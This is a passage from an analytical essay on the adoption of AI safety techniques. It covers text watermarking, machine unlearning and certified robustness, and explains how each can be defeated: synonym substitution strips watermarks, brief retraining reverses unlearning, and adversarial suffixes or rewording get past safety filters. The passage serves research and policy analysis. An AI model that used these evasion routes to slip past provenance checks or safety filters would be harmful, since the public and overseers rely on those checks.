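OpenAI took longer. On 19 August, MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) noted that the company still hadn't announced its measures, although it had built a text watermark years before. On 5 October, OpenAI introduced a new watermark called textGrain. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, would use it by default for eligible text in the EU, while businesses using OpenAI's API could turn it on anywhere. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company didn't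 make the watermark a worldwide default, which suggests that it still saw some drawback to using it where no law required it.

Some customers did object to the watermark. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argued that a writing tool should never give up any clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press release might carry an AI signature even if a press officer used Claude only to tidy it. Anthropic answered that light editing leaves few words for the watermark to use, and that its tests had found no effect on quality. OpenAI had feared this kind of complaint, but one angry writer isn't evidence of how many customers left.

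Watermarking now counts as a success by the definition of adoption used here, since several leading developers use it or have committed to it. It is less certain whether it protects anybody. On psychology texts, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target of one false alarm per 100 unmarked texts. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where word choice is more limited. For 400-token passages, Fan Xiaoli (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports that detection fell from 92% to 66% when a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and to 17% when a quarter were.

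Suppose schools check 10,000 short essays, 500 of which came from ChatGPT. If those 500 were unedited, a detector of this quality would catch 475 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the other essays. If the students had first replaced a quarter of the words, it would catch 85 and still wrongly flag 95. OpenAI has limited its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because of missed watermarks and false alarms. That seems sensible if schools might treat a result as proof.

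But a watermark does little for people who can't check for it. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that people had no effective detection tools (*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations*, 2026).

Better detectors would solve only part of this problem, because each company has its own key. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a hundred companies run the same open model and each marks its text differently. A reader who sees a suspicious post may then have to check it with a hundred separate services. A shared service that could query all of them would be a complementary asset, but no single developer has much reason to build it.

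More research money in 2023 would probably not have put a watermark into ChatGPT, because OpenAI already had one and chose not to use it. The main obstacle was that companies had little to gain from watermarking, and the law removed much of that obstacle. Companies then paid for improvements themselves. Li Xiang, the textGrain paper's first author and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fan that some earlier schemes could leave no choice of word once the key and the preceding text were fixed, which made repeated answers too alike. His team's method sets an explicit limit on how much the watermark can restrict word choice.

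Mistral published its own scheme in December 2026, on the day the four extra months ended. Mistral reports detecting 91% to 95% of 256-token texts with a target of one false alarm per 1,000. These are the company's own comparisons, as OpenAI's were, but they suggest that detection can still improve. Public money might now do the most good if spent on a shared detection service.

### Machine unlearning

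Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove something it learned. The idea came from privacy research, where the purpose was to delete a person's records from a model without retraining it from scratch. In AI safety, researchers usually want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system.

Unlearning would be extremely useful if it worked, because it could remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model for a small fraction of the cost of retraining. The alternative, filtering the training data, has to happen before or during training, so a developer that discovers the dangerous knowledge later would have to repeat some or all of the training.

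*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a common test. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on material that is related to dangerous work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but safe enough to publish.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It retrains part of the model to push its activations on dangerous text towards a random pattern, which makes them useless to the later layers, while keeping its activations on ordinary text close to what they were before. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 25% on each test.

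| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% |

After RMU, the model scored close to chance on the dangerous subjects and lost only one percentage point elsewhere. But a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% by always choosing the longest answer, and a model that had merely forgotten some facts could still have done the same. The unlearned model scored far below that. RMU may therefore have disrupted how the model handles these subjects while leaving much of the knowledge in place.

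Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that people could reverse unlearning by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. That few examples can hardly teach a model a whole branch of biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. Methods that suppress a concept such as violence inside the model have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues described the protection of open-weight models as immature overall.

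The experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 still listed reliable unlearning as something for researchers to develop, and considered filtering the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model.

This weakness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Unlearning might hold up better in closed models, because their developers control who may retrain them and how. But these developers also have less need for unlearning, since they can use probes and filters and relax them for trusted users.

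No frontier developer seems to have reported using unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a deployed model. Bengio and colleagues say only that both model providers and researchers have been exploring it.

Unlearning has stalled mainly because the methods are technically weak. Money for the middle stage would pay for trials on larger models and for fitting the method into a developer's software, but unlearning fails even on small models that a university can afford to run. A grant would be more useful at an earlier stage, for research into methods that actually delete knowledge. If somebody found one, developers of open-weight models would have a strong reason to try it, since they can't rely on filters outside the model.

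### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

For most defences against attempts to fool an AI system, the evidence that they work comes from tests. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, found few serious weaknesses in its classifiers, but this doesn't rule out a better attack. Certified robustness instead provides a mathematical proof that no attack below a certain size can change the system's answer.

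An attacker can often make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) made a defense against such attacks practical for large image classifiers. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A tiny change to the original image can't alter the vote much, because the noise in each copy is much larger than the change.

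If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most likely class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

R measures the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, where each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A standard test image has about 150,000 of these values. An attacker who spreads a change of 0.64 evenly across them alters each by less than half a brightness step, on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file.

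The proof is sound, but applying it takes a lot of computation, and it covers only small changes. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Even if every copy got the same answer, the largest radius they could certify at this noise level would be about 1.9. Noise also makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, but the team could guarantee a correct answer against changes of up to 0.5 for only 49% of the images.

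This kind of guarantee carries over poorly to a chatbot. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but words have no equivalent small change. Engineers can add noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, but an attacker who swaps a single word can change those numbers a lot. A small change to text can also change its meaning, as when adding "not" reverses an instruction, while an attacker may rewrite a whole request and still ask for the same thing. Finally, a classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, while a chatbot can phrase an answer in many ways, so it is unclear what the copies should vote on.

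The cost is a problem too. If one chatbot answer costs half a cent to produce, 100,000 noisy copies would cost $500.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tried to adapt the idea in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, which proposed a method called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 nonsense tokens to the end of a harmful request so that a safety filter will miss it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions must be the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack fails.

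This guarantee holds only against additions of a known length in a known place. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 100 tokens, the filter has to check 166,751 versions. Checking more versions also causes more wrong refusals, because the system blocks a prompt if any version looks harmful. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of texts could block up to 2.1% of harmless prompts after 21 checks. The method doesn't protect against an attacker who rewords the request.

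*SmoothLLM* (2023), by Robey, Wong and colleagues, is closer to the original method. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a vote across the results to decide whether an attack has succeeded. This works very well against attacks that rely on an exact string of odd characters, because changing a few characters breaks them. But its guarantee depends on the attack being fragile in this way, and a persuasive story in ordinary English can still work after many such changes.

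Hase and colleagues (2025) went back to adding noise inside the model in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. They combined the noisy results each time the model chose a token, so they did not need to compare whole answers. They reported a better balance between robustness and usefulness than earlier defences offered, but their experiments do not certify the model against every possible change of wording.

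No frontier developer seems to have reported using certified robustness to protect a chatbot, although demand for stronger defences is high. Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The main obstacle is that the technique fits chatbots poorly, because its guarantee does not cover the attacks people actually use. A large grant could pay for the noisy copies, but it would not solve this problem. Someone would first have to define a set of prompt changes wide enough to include realistic attacks and narrow enough to prove something about.

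### What the record leaves out

None of these techniques failed mainly for lack of money in the middle stage, but this may partly reflect which techniques are well known enough to study. A method that fails publicly leaves papers, benchmarks and later studies of what went wrong, while one that a doctoral student gives up on because the university has too few GPUs may leave none of these.

Suppose 20 techniques fail, ten for lack of resources and ten for other reasons. If only two of the resource failures leave a public record, but eight of the others do, lack of resources will account for a fifth of the published failures when its true share is half. The real proportions are unknown, so although these three histories are good evidence that other causes matter, they are poor evidence that lack of resources is rarely the cause.

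Companies also abandon work without announcing it. OpenAI's first text watermark had been ready for about a year when journalists reported on it. Without that report, an outsider might have concluded that OpenAI lacked the technology or that academics had failed to make watermarking practical.

Some techniques that seem unused may be in use, because a developer might keep a safeguard secret so that attackers can't study it, or not think it worth mentioning. Watermarking is now easier to track because companies have to show European regulators that they mark their output. Developers have no comparable reason to report whether they use unlearning or smoothing, so the difference in adoption is probably somewhat smaller than it appears.
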